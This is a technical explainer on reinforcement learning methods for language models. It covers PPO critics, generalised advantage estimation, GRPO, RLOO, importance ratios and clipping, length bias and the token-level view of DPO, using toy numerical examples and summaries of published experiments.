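In the toy model, the exact gradient of the average score with respect to the logit of b at the first step is 0.08. One sampled response gives an estimate of 0.8 if it is "bb", which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. The estimates average to 0.08, so the method is unbiased, but no single estimate is close to that value.

The noise in the gradient estimate can grow with the length of the response, because the score multiplies a random term for each token. For scores between 0 and 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to the number of tokens, provided that the typical size of each token's gradient stays bounded.

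A baseline is a number b subtracted from the score before the score multiplies the gradients. Subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient. At any prefix, the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the possible tokens is Σₐ ∇π(a | s), the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The baseline may therefore depend on the prompt and the prefix, but not on the token being evaluated.

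The table gives the variance of the toy estimate with three multipliers. The estimate averages 0.08 with each of them. The last column adds 10 to every score, which doesn't change which responses are better.

| Multiplier for the first token | Variance | Variance with 10 added to every score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.058 | 17.3 |
| Score minus the average score | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Exact advantage | 0.014 | 0.014 |

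The last column matters in RLHF because preference pairs leave a constant in the reward model undetermined for each prompt. Without a baseline, this arbitrary constant could drown out the signal. The exact advantage reduces variance further because it averages over all possible continuations after the token. Its variance is almost the lowest possible, according to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), but in practice developers have to estimate it.

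### PPO in RLHF, step by step

Each round of PPO starts with the current policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the reference model supplies the probability that it would have given each token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the usual way to combine them. Each token has the reward

rₜ = −β log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / ρ(yₜ | sₜ)]

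and the last token also receives the score r(x, y). The rewards add up to r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)], whose average is the objective J from the previous section.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives an initial b a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.2 under the reference model. The penalty for writing b is then 0.1 × ln 2.5, or about 0.092. If a second b has a probability of 0.875 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, it adds a penalty of about 0.056. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus, but the average penalty over all possible next tokens at a prefix, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is never negative.

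PPO estimates the value of each prefix with a second network, called a critic, which is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic gives a value for every position in one pass over the response. Developers train it to minimise the squared difference between its prediction at each prefix and the reward that followed. Over many continuations, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward, which is the value of the prefix. The reward model stays fixed during this stage, but the critic has to keep learning because the value of a prefix changes with the policy.

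The next step turns these predictions into advantages. Write V̂ for the critic's prediction, and set it to zero once the response has ended. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is its reward plus the change in predicted value:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated walking robots, also counts later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

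Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This form leaves out the discount factor, which is normally 1 for language models. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus V̂(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. With λ = 0, only δₜ remains, so the estimate uses the critic's prediction at the next prefix instead of the actual outcome, which is called bootstrapping. This removes the noise from later tokens, but any error in the critic biases the gradient. A value of λ between 0 and 1 trades noise against bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous, since more samples reduce noise but can't correct a biased gradient.

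Suppose the toy critic correctly predicts 0.1 at the start but also predicts 0.1 at the prefix "b", where the true value is 0.5. If we ignore the KL cost, δ₁ is 0 because the prediction doesn't change after the first b, and δ₂ is 0.9 if the second token is b or −0.1 if it is a. The estimated advantage of the first b is therefore 0.9λ or −0.1λ, with an average of 0.4λ. This average is the correct 0.4 when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 the first b gets no credit. If the critic correctly predicted 0.5 at "b", the estimate with λ = 0 would be 0.4 every time.

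In reward shaping terms, δₜ is the shaped reward when V̂ is the potential function. With λ = 1, the shaping does not change the average gradient. A smaller λ discounts the shaped rewards, so a poor potential function can bias the gradient.

PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive Âₜ and lowers the probability of those with negative Âₜ, clipping the importance ratio to limit each update. Training this way can require four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

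### GRPO removes the critic

Group relative policy optimisation comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the critic as a heavy burden on memory and computation, and as hard to train when only the last token has a score. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses with scores r₁, …, r_G. Every token in response i then gets the same advantage:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

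The update averages the clipped PPO objective over the tokens of each response, then over the group of responses to the same question. The developers sampled 64 responses per question and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions. The tuned model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Suppose a group consists of "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and only "bb" scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so both tokens of "bb" have an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other responses has −0.58. The first token of "ba" gets a negative advantage even though only the second was a mistake. Other samples correct this error on average, but the update discards all information about where in the response the mistake occurred. If all responses in a group have the same score, every advantage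 is zero and the prompt contributes nothing beyond the KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO magnify score differences more when most responses to a prompt get the same score. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses succeed, so GRPO multiplies the differences by 2. When only one in 64 succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so GRPO multiplies them by about 8. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

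GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the rewards into the loss. In PPO, a token's advantage includes the KL penalties on the later tokens it leads to, whereas GRPO penalises each token separately. GRPO estimates the divergence at each sampled token as ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1, which is never negative and averages to KL(π ‖ ρ). But differentiating this expression at the sampled tokens gives, on average, the gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π), which has the two models in the opposite order. GRPO's training target is therefore not exactly the optimal policy π* derived in the previous section.

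*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores individual reasoning steps. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so it can vary within a response. This restores some credit assignment but requires a reward model that can score incomplete responses.

### Simple methods were enough for short responses

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether RLHF needed the critic. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise posts, and Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with reference responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

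| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (RLOO), four responses | Average score of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of earlier scores | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic at each prefix, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Critic at each prefix, with GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

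RLOO is close to GRPO. In a group of four responses, subtracting the group's mean reward from a response's reward gives exactly three quarters of the RLOO value, which subtracts the mean of the other three. The two methods therefore differ mainly in GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its treatment of the KL penalty.

The most informative comparison is between REINFORCE, which used a single running average as its baseline, and the vanilla policy gradient, which used a critic to set a separate baseline for each prefix. The vanilla policy gradient did no better. In a separate test with PPO, the reward fell steadily as the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the gradient isn't very noisy, and reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias.

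PPO's low score on dialogue with Llama is weaker evidence, because its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, so the training run may have gone wrong. RLOO also drew more samples per prompt than the single-sample methods. Ahmadian and colleagues used another language model as the judge and didn't measure how well it agreed with people. Still, the results showed that in RLHF with short responses, the benefits of a critic could be too small to justify the trouble of training one. The experiments didn't test long reasoning, where a single mistake can ruin hundreds of later tokens.

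### Measuring a prefix's value by restarting

A developer can estimate a prefix's value without a critic because a language model can restart from any prefix. In the toy model, the developer could sample nine continuations of "b" and count how many earn the reward. If five do, the estimated value is 5/9, or 0.56, and the true value is 0.5. If one of nine samples from the start earns the reward, the estimate there is 1/9, or 0.11. The estimated advantage of an initial "b" is the difference, 4/9 or 0.44, which is close to the true 0.4.

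That result was fairly lucky. The standard error of the estimate at "b" is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 9, about 0.17, and the error in the advantage is typically about 0.19. With 256 samples, the standard error at "b" falls to 0.03. The estimates are unbiased for any number of samples, but accurate ones need many. Even nine continuations from every token of a 1,000-token response would require 9,000 new samples.

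Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, reduced the computation by dividing each solution into reasoning steps and giving all tokens in a step the same advantage. They used nine continuations per step and kept the rest of PPO unchanged, including settings tuned for PPO. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets.

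The extra sampling made each round up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best result with nine times fewer updates for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one, so it took about a third of PPO's time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. It also didn't need the critic, which takes up 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

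One test compared the critic's predictions for the 7B model on MATH with averages of 256 continuations. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while the nine-sample estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. In a second test, each method had to pick the best of five possible next steps, and the critic stayed near chance for most of training. Its errors also grew as the solution progressed, perhaps because openings resemble the training data more than later steps do.

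The 70–90% figure partly reflects the kind of solutions in the test. When the true value is exactly 0.5, the closest estimates that nine samples can give are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05, so high accuracy is only possible if most prefixes have values near 0 or 1. This fits with Kazemnejad and colleagues also having found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. Giving every token the same advantage adds noise at those steps, but there is little credit to assign, so the benefit of measuring values comes from the few steps that decide the outcome.

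To assign credit within a response, a critic has to detect which step went wrong. Explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that a critic's predictions account for, is a standard check, but a critic can score well on it just by telling easy problems from hard ones. The critic's explained variance here was 0.7 to 0.9, which had suggested that nothing was wrong.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

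By 2025, responses in reasoning tasks were often thousands of tokens long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With standard PPO, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer and did not favour short responses, and the researchers traced the problem to the critic.

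One cause was the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score text only at the end of a response, and it tends to give incomplete text lower scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts a higher value with almost every new token, which makes δₜ positive regardless of quality. GAE adds up these false gains, so early tokens get the largest false advantages. The claim that this bias shortens responses is partly an inference, but an intervention supports it. Training the critic first on the outcomes of responses from a fixed policy prevented the collapse in length.

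The other cause was using λ = 0.95 in the critic's training targets. The final reward's contribution to the target shrinks by 5% per token, so only 0.6% is left after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. For early prefixes, the critic then learns from its other predictions instead of the actual outcome. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages, because noise harms regression less than it harms a policy update.

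With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% of AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, GRPO solved 38.9% and the repaired PPO 48.8%. The gain from 5.6 to 49.0 in the paper's introduction appears to compare PPO at the lower limit with the repaired PPO at the higher one.

λ = 1 was a poor choice for the policy here, unlike in the RLHF experiments. With the repaired critic, it gave 29.4% on AIME, compared with 41.3% for λ = 0.95 and 41.9% for λ = 0.99. The version without separate λ values had the same main score as λ = 1 and matched it on two other measures. The two sets of results may come from the same setting, in which case the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a λ below 1 in the critic's targets.

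When λ is below 1, value predictions at later prefixes remain in the advantage and bias the policy gradient if they are wrong. Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias, but their derivation only removes the value used as the baseline. Their method worked because the critic had become accurate enough for the remaining bias to be worth accepting.

### Value estimators in 2026

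GRPO and related methods became the standard way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues found that critic-free updates and complete outcomes dominated the literature, and that few researchers had explored bootstrapping. But several papers that year reconsidered whether the problem was critics in general or how developers had trained them.

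In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the critic of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted almost the same value throughout a response, even where repeated sampling showed that the chance of success had jumped or fallen. They call this value flattening. As training progressed, the critic got better at telling successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

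They trace part of the problem to the loss. When the only reward is the final score R and λ is 1, every prefix in a response has the same target, R. If v₁, …, v_T are the predictions and v̄ is their average, the loss is

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term penalises any variation within the response. In the toy model, the true values before the two tokens of "bb" are 0.1 and 0.5. Replacing both with their average, 0.3, lowers the loss on this response from 0.53 to 0.49.

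Flat predictions still aren't optimal over all responses. The toy responses all begin at the same prefix, and training on all their outcomes brings the prediction there back to 0.1. In real training, most long prefixes occur in only one sampled response, so no other outcome corrects the prediction there. The critic has to learn how values differ between prefixes by generalising from similar ones.

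Li and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that neighbouring prefixes differ by just one token and so produce many nearly identical updates. They therefore train the critic on only three widely spaced prefixes per response. Compared with standard PPO, this cut the error in how predictions varied within a response by 36% at 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The trained policies also did better on maths and other reasoning tests. The uneven gains suggest that sparse training reduces flattening but doesn't eliminate it.

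Other proposals change the critic itself or the information it receives. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) replaces a critic that outputs a single number with a generative one. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) argues that ordinary critics may fail because their internal representations don't match how the policy uses earlier text. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic information that the policy can't use, such as a reference solution, which is possible because the critic is only needed during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) continues training with a frozen critic's calibrated value as the only reward. It attributes critics' instability to how developers optimise them rather than to value estimation itself.

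Wei and colleagues offer the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because each used a single batch size, the number of responses per update. A larger batch averages out noise but doesn't remove the bias from an inaccurate critic. They approximate how well a batch of size B points in the right direction by

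c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c measures how closely the average update matches the true gradient, and ν measures the noise. A perfect match gives 1. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 responses, PPO scores 0.50 and GRPO 0.37. With 1,024 responses, PPO scores 0.76 and GRPO 0.85. The two are equal at about 433 responses.

These numbers are invented, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Wei and colleagues scaled λ with response length so that the final outcome kept a minimum weight even at the first token. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. At a batch size of 1,024 responses, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic. It only drew level with the other two versions, one at 1,024 responses and the other at 256. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out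 tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens of context. Both PPO versions tested on these tasks were still ahead at 512 responses, and GRPO drew level only at 2,048.

This helps reconcile the earlier results. On short responses, the gradient may have so little noise that a critic mainly adds bias. A good critic is more useful on long tasks, where noise is a bigger problem and each response takes more computation to generate. Unlike critics in ordinary RLHF, however, these critics saw privileged information and, in the maths experiments, were also pretrained. The terminal experiments used a single training run per setting, so they can't show how much the results vary between runs. After counting the computation used to train the critic, Wei and colleagues found that it was worthwhile mainly when little computation was available. At larger batch sizes, GRPO caught up and needed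 less computation for similar accuracy.

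## Does it matter whether the action is a token or the whole response?

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it makes little use of the idea that each token is a separate action. A developer could instead treat the whole response as one action. The prompt is then the only state, and the episode ends after one step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both versions and notes that both are in wide use.

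### The same objective and the same gradient

Both descriptions have the same objective, and the same gradient if the baseline depends only on the prompt. With the response as the action, each sample contributes its score minus the baseline, times ∇ log π(y | x). Since ∇ log π(y | x) is the sum of the gradients of the token log-probabilities, treating tokens as the actions gives the same contribution for every sampled response, not just on average. Suppose the original toy model writes "bb", which scores 1, and the baseline is 0.1. Either way, the update raises the logit of b by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the first step and by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the second.

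The token-level and whole-response descriptions differ when a developer uses a quantity defined only for prefixes, such as a critic's value. As the previous section showed, a baseline that depends on the prefix changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not the estimate's average.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, argue for the token description because PPO was designed for problems with many steps, yet the usual code puts the whole learned score on the last token. They extracted a reward for every token from a model trained with DPO and ran PPO on those rewards. This beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat responses. This is evidence that denser rewards help, but not that the choice of description matters when the only reward is one score for the whole response.

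### Old samples need importance ratios

Generating long responses is slow, so developers often sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older policy μ, but the gradient formula requires samples from the current policy π. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each sample's contribution by its importance ratio, which is its probability under π divided by its probability under μ.

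The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely under the updated model, the response ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. This is an extreme case because every token's probability rises. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the response ratio typically lies between 0.73 and 1.37. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it typically lies between 1/24 and 24.

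For responses sampled from μ that played no part in the update, the ratio averages 1, so a ratio of 21,000 can occur at most about once in 21,000 samples. Response ratios give the correct gradient on average, but that average can depend on rare responses with enormous weights. Most batches contain none of these responses, and when one does appear, it outweighs the rest of the batch.

PPO and GRPO avoid this by multiplying each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone, but this introduces bias. Suppose the samples come from the original toy model, and the updated policy raises the probability of an initial b from 0.2 to 0.5 and the probability of a second b after it from 0.5 to 0.875. The token ratios for "bb" are 2.5 and 1.75, and their product is 4.375. The table gives the average gradient with respect to the logit of b at each step.

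| Weight on each token's gradient | First step | Second step, after b |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (fresh samples from π) | 0.219 | 0.055 |
| Ratio of the whole response | 0.219 | 0.055 |
| Ratio of the token alone | 0.125 | 0.022 |
| Product of ratios up to and including the token | 0.125 | 0.055 |

At the first step, the token ratio credits an initial "b" with the old policy's 50% chance of finishing well, although the new policy's chance is 87.5%. At the second step, it weights the prefix "b" by its 20% frequency under the old policy, although the new policy produces it 50% of the time.

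In general, token ratios give an unbiased gradient for a different objective, according to Han and Hu's *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026). This objective scores the new policy's token choices at the prefixes the old policy reached, with the old policy writing the rest of the response. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the gap between the two objectives by the product of the largest possible advantage, the square of the response length and a per-token KL divergence. If token probabilities change by about 1%, that divergence is around 0.00005. The bound is then half the largest advantage for 100 tokens and 50 times the largest advantage for 1,000. The 1,000-token bound guarantees nothing when scores lie between 0 and 1. The true gap may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

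### Clipping tokens or whole responses

PPO also clips the ratios to keep the policy close to the one that produced the samples. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. For example, if the old policy gave a token with a positive advantage a probability of 0.1, the token stops contributing to raising that probability once it exceeds 0.12.

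Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. The score judges a whole response, so their method, GSPO, computes one ratio per response and clips whole responses. The raw ratio would be unusable with an ordinary range, because a 1,000-token response would exceed 1.2 as soon as each token became 0.02% more likely. GSPO therefore takes a root that depends on the length:

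s = [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios.

In the 1,000-token example, s is 1.01. Alibaba's Qwen team clipped s at 0.9997 and 1.0004, so GSPO drops the whole response if the advantage is positive. GRPO, with the team's token range of 0.8 to 1.27, keeps all 1,000 tokens. GSPO's range allows a raw response ratio between 0.74 and 1.49 for 1,000 tokens, but between 0.05 and 55 for 10,000, so long responses can drift much further as a whole.

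"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" tests GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, splitting each batch into four mini-batches. With equal computation, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and did better on competition maths and programming, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The paper takes this as a sign that GRPO's token gradients are noisy.

The theoretical objection to token ratios is weaker. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that a token ratio can't correct the distribution because it rests on a single sample from each next-token distribution. But a response is also a single sample from its own distribution, and in both cases the averaging happens across the batch. The problem Han and Hu identify is that token ratios average to the gradient of a slightly different objective. GSPO's ratio isn't an exact correction either. For "bb" in the toy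 example it is about 2.1, while the exact ratio is 4.375.

The type of network also affected the comparison. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. After one update, about 10% of the experts active for the same response had changed, which made individual token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO converged properly only with Routing Replay, a technique that records the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios. GSPO didn't need it, because the probability of a whole response is less sensitive to such changes.

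Ratios can cause trouble in other networks too. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with images, and GRPO, RLOO and a related method all collapsed partway through. PPO's clipping limits only one side of the ratio, so if a token in a bad response has become five times as likely, its gradient is multiplied by five. Capping the ratio at 3 for negative advantages prevented the collapse, and so did removing ratios from the loss. Clipping still mattered, although it affected only about 1% of the ratios. Without ratios or clipping, the responses shrank to trivial text that earned the reward for correct formatting. These runs suggest that unlimited ratios on bad responses caused the collapse, and developers can fix that without treating the whole response as the action.

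*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise called GMPO, which uses a response-level ratio but clips token by token. GMPO's developers found that this was less aggressive than clipping whole responses and better kept the ratios within a narrow range.

Clipping also affects baselines. Without it, the weighted gradients average to zero at every prefix, so adding a constant to all scores has no effect on average. With clipped ratios, the gradients no longer average to zero. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's average score corrects for this with response ratios. With token ratios, a bias generally remains because the average weighted gradient differs between prefixes and can be correlated with the score. Removing the bias requires subtracting that average at each prefix, which is feasible because it is a sum over the vocabulary rather than over all possible responses.

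### When the token-level objective is a good approximation

In December 2025, five months after GSPO, many of the same researchers published a qualified defence of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as 1 + δₜ. Multiplying the ratios gives

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δₙ) = 1 + Σₜ δₜ + terms such as δ₁δ₂

If the δₜ are small enough that their products are negligible, the gradient of the response-level objective becomes the gradient of the token-level objective. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the response-level objective, which is the one developers care about.

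The longer the response, the smaller each δₜ must be for the approximation to hold. In the 1% example, each δₜ is 0.01, but their sum is 10, so the approximation gives 11 instead of about 21,000. If each token is 0.01% more likely, the approximation gives 1.1, close to the exact ratio of 1.105. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the difference between the two gradients for a single response. The bound contains the exponential of the summed absolute log ratios, minus 1, which is also about 21,000 in the 1% example.

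The ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update. Developers usually sample responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. The two use different numerical routines, and often different precision, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities. The sampling program can also give different results for the same text, depending on what else it is processing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change the probabilities much more.

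The token ratio therefore has two factors:

π(a | s) / μ(a | s) = [π_old(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × [π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

Here μ is the old policy as the sampling program computes it, and π_old is the same policy as the training program computes it. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.49. An update then raises the trainer's probability by 5%, to 0.5145. The ratio of this new probability to the sampler's is about 1.03, which is the product of 0.98 from the mismatch and 1.05 from the update.

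The Qwen team tested this account with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 maths problems, sampling in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit precision to make the mismatch between the two large. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 responses to each. When they made one update per batch, the basic policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and had the highest accuracy. Without the correction for software mismatch, training soon collapsed, even though they sampled each batch with the same parameters they then updated.

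With two, four or eight updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and Routing Replay. Replaying the experts chosen by the training program worked better with two updates, while replaying those chosen by the sampling program worked better with four or eight. A drawback of replay is that it trains the network with experts that it might not select on its own. With one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy.

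These results support the claim that token ratios work when the two policies stay close. They don't show that token clipping is better than GSPO, because the team left whole-response clipping to future work. The July comparison used a form of GRPO without the correction for software mismatch. A direct test of GSPO against the corrected token method would be more informative than either paper's results.

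Han and Hu also point out that a small enough step on the token objective is guaranteed to improve only on the policy that produced the samples, which is the sampling program's version. If that version is worse than the training program's, an update can improve on it and still leave the trained model worse than before. Making the two programs agree more closely reduces this risk.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token. It proves that this gives an unbiased gradient with lower variance than the whole-response ratio, since the ratios of later tokens add noise without correcting how often the prefix occurs. The proof assumes that each token's advantage is known. The paper's algorithm instead uses the final score of a response that the old policy completed, so it still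 scores early tokens using the old policy's continuations. In the last row of the toy table, the gradient is therefore correct at the second step but not at the first.

The product can also become very large. If each token is 1% more likely, the product is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore clip it, limiting its logarithm to a range that widens with the square root of the position, because the sum of t independent log ratios typically grows at that rate. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters to solve maths problems by writing and running Python code. Their method had a higher average score than GRPO and GSPO at both sizes. Clipping brings back some bias, so these results are evidence for the method as a whole rather than for exact correction.

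### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens by dividing by the response's length, whereas the policy gradient contains a sum over tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that this division penalises each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, and reinforces each token more in short correct answers than in long ones. For example, if a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token response but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token response.

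This matters for interpreting reasoning models, because researchers often took growing responses during training as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the scores. Responses became longer with both methods as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. The loss function therefore caused some of the growth. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

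When the Qwen team added only the division by length to their basic method in their December experiments, training stayed stable but accuracy fell. The problem is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it doesn't cause this problem because every training sequence has the same length.

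DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group get equal weight apart from their advantages and ratios. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to write longer answers when it was wrong than when it was correct. Hard problems may lead to longer and less accurate answers under any method, so this difference in length alone doesn't measure the bias.

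Treating the whole response as the action doesn't remove length bias. The |y|-th root in GSPO's ratio puts a factor of 1/|y| in front of its gradient, just as in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is stronger in GSPO and links this to GSPO clipping many more tokens, whereas in GRPO the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance.

### Actions of several tokens

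A developer can also treat a span of tokens, such as a phrase or a reasoning step, as one action. With fresh samples and a baseline that depends only on the prompt, the gradient is again the same, because grouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. With a critic, only the prefixes at the boundaries between spans need values. VinePPO, described in the previous section, similarly gave all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage.

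When samples come from an older policy, the length of the span determines the balance between bias and variance. If each token is 1% more likely under the new policy than the old one, the probability ratio is 1.10 for a span of 10 tokens, 1.22 for 20 and 2.7 for 100. A clipping limit of 1.2 would keep the 10-token span and exclude the longer ones. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports this trade-off for a ratio that covers several consecutive tokens. Including more future tokens reduced the bias, but multiplying their ratios greatly increased the variance and the share of clipped tokens. The paper's method therefore gives less weight to tokens further ahead.

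### The token is a convention

Even the smallest action, a single token, depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, whose vocabulary is fixed before training. If the vocabulary contains "un", "happy" and "unhappy", the model can write "unhappy" as one token or two. The probability of the word is the sum over both ways of writing it, but training computes ratios and penalties for the particular tokens that the model sampled.

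Suppose the reference model writes "unhappy" as one token with probability 0.3 and as two tokens with probability 0.1, and tuning swaps these probabilities. The word's total probability stays at 0.4, so a reader would notice no difference. But the importance ratios for the two tokenisations are 1/3 and 3, and the swap adds 0.22 to the KL divergence. The response-level formulas have the same problem, because y is a sequence of tokens rather than the text a person reads.

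If a program saves a response as text and tokenises it again before training, it may wrongly compute ratios for tokens the model never sampled. A different tokeniser would also change the number of actions, the length GRPO divides by, and the ratios that clipping limits, even if the text and its score stayed the same.

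## What does direct preference optimisation learn about individual tokens?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and treated the whole response as a single action. The label on a pair doesn't identify which tokens made one response better, but the trained model gives a probability to every token at every prefix. Dividing these by the reference model's probabilities produces a score for each token, and several research groups have used such scores as rewards. How well justified this is depends on what preference pairs can determine about single tokens.

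### The loss for whole responses

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other one, and replace π* with the model π that the developer is training. The difference in reward, called the margin, is then

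m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x)]

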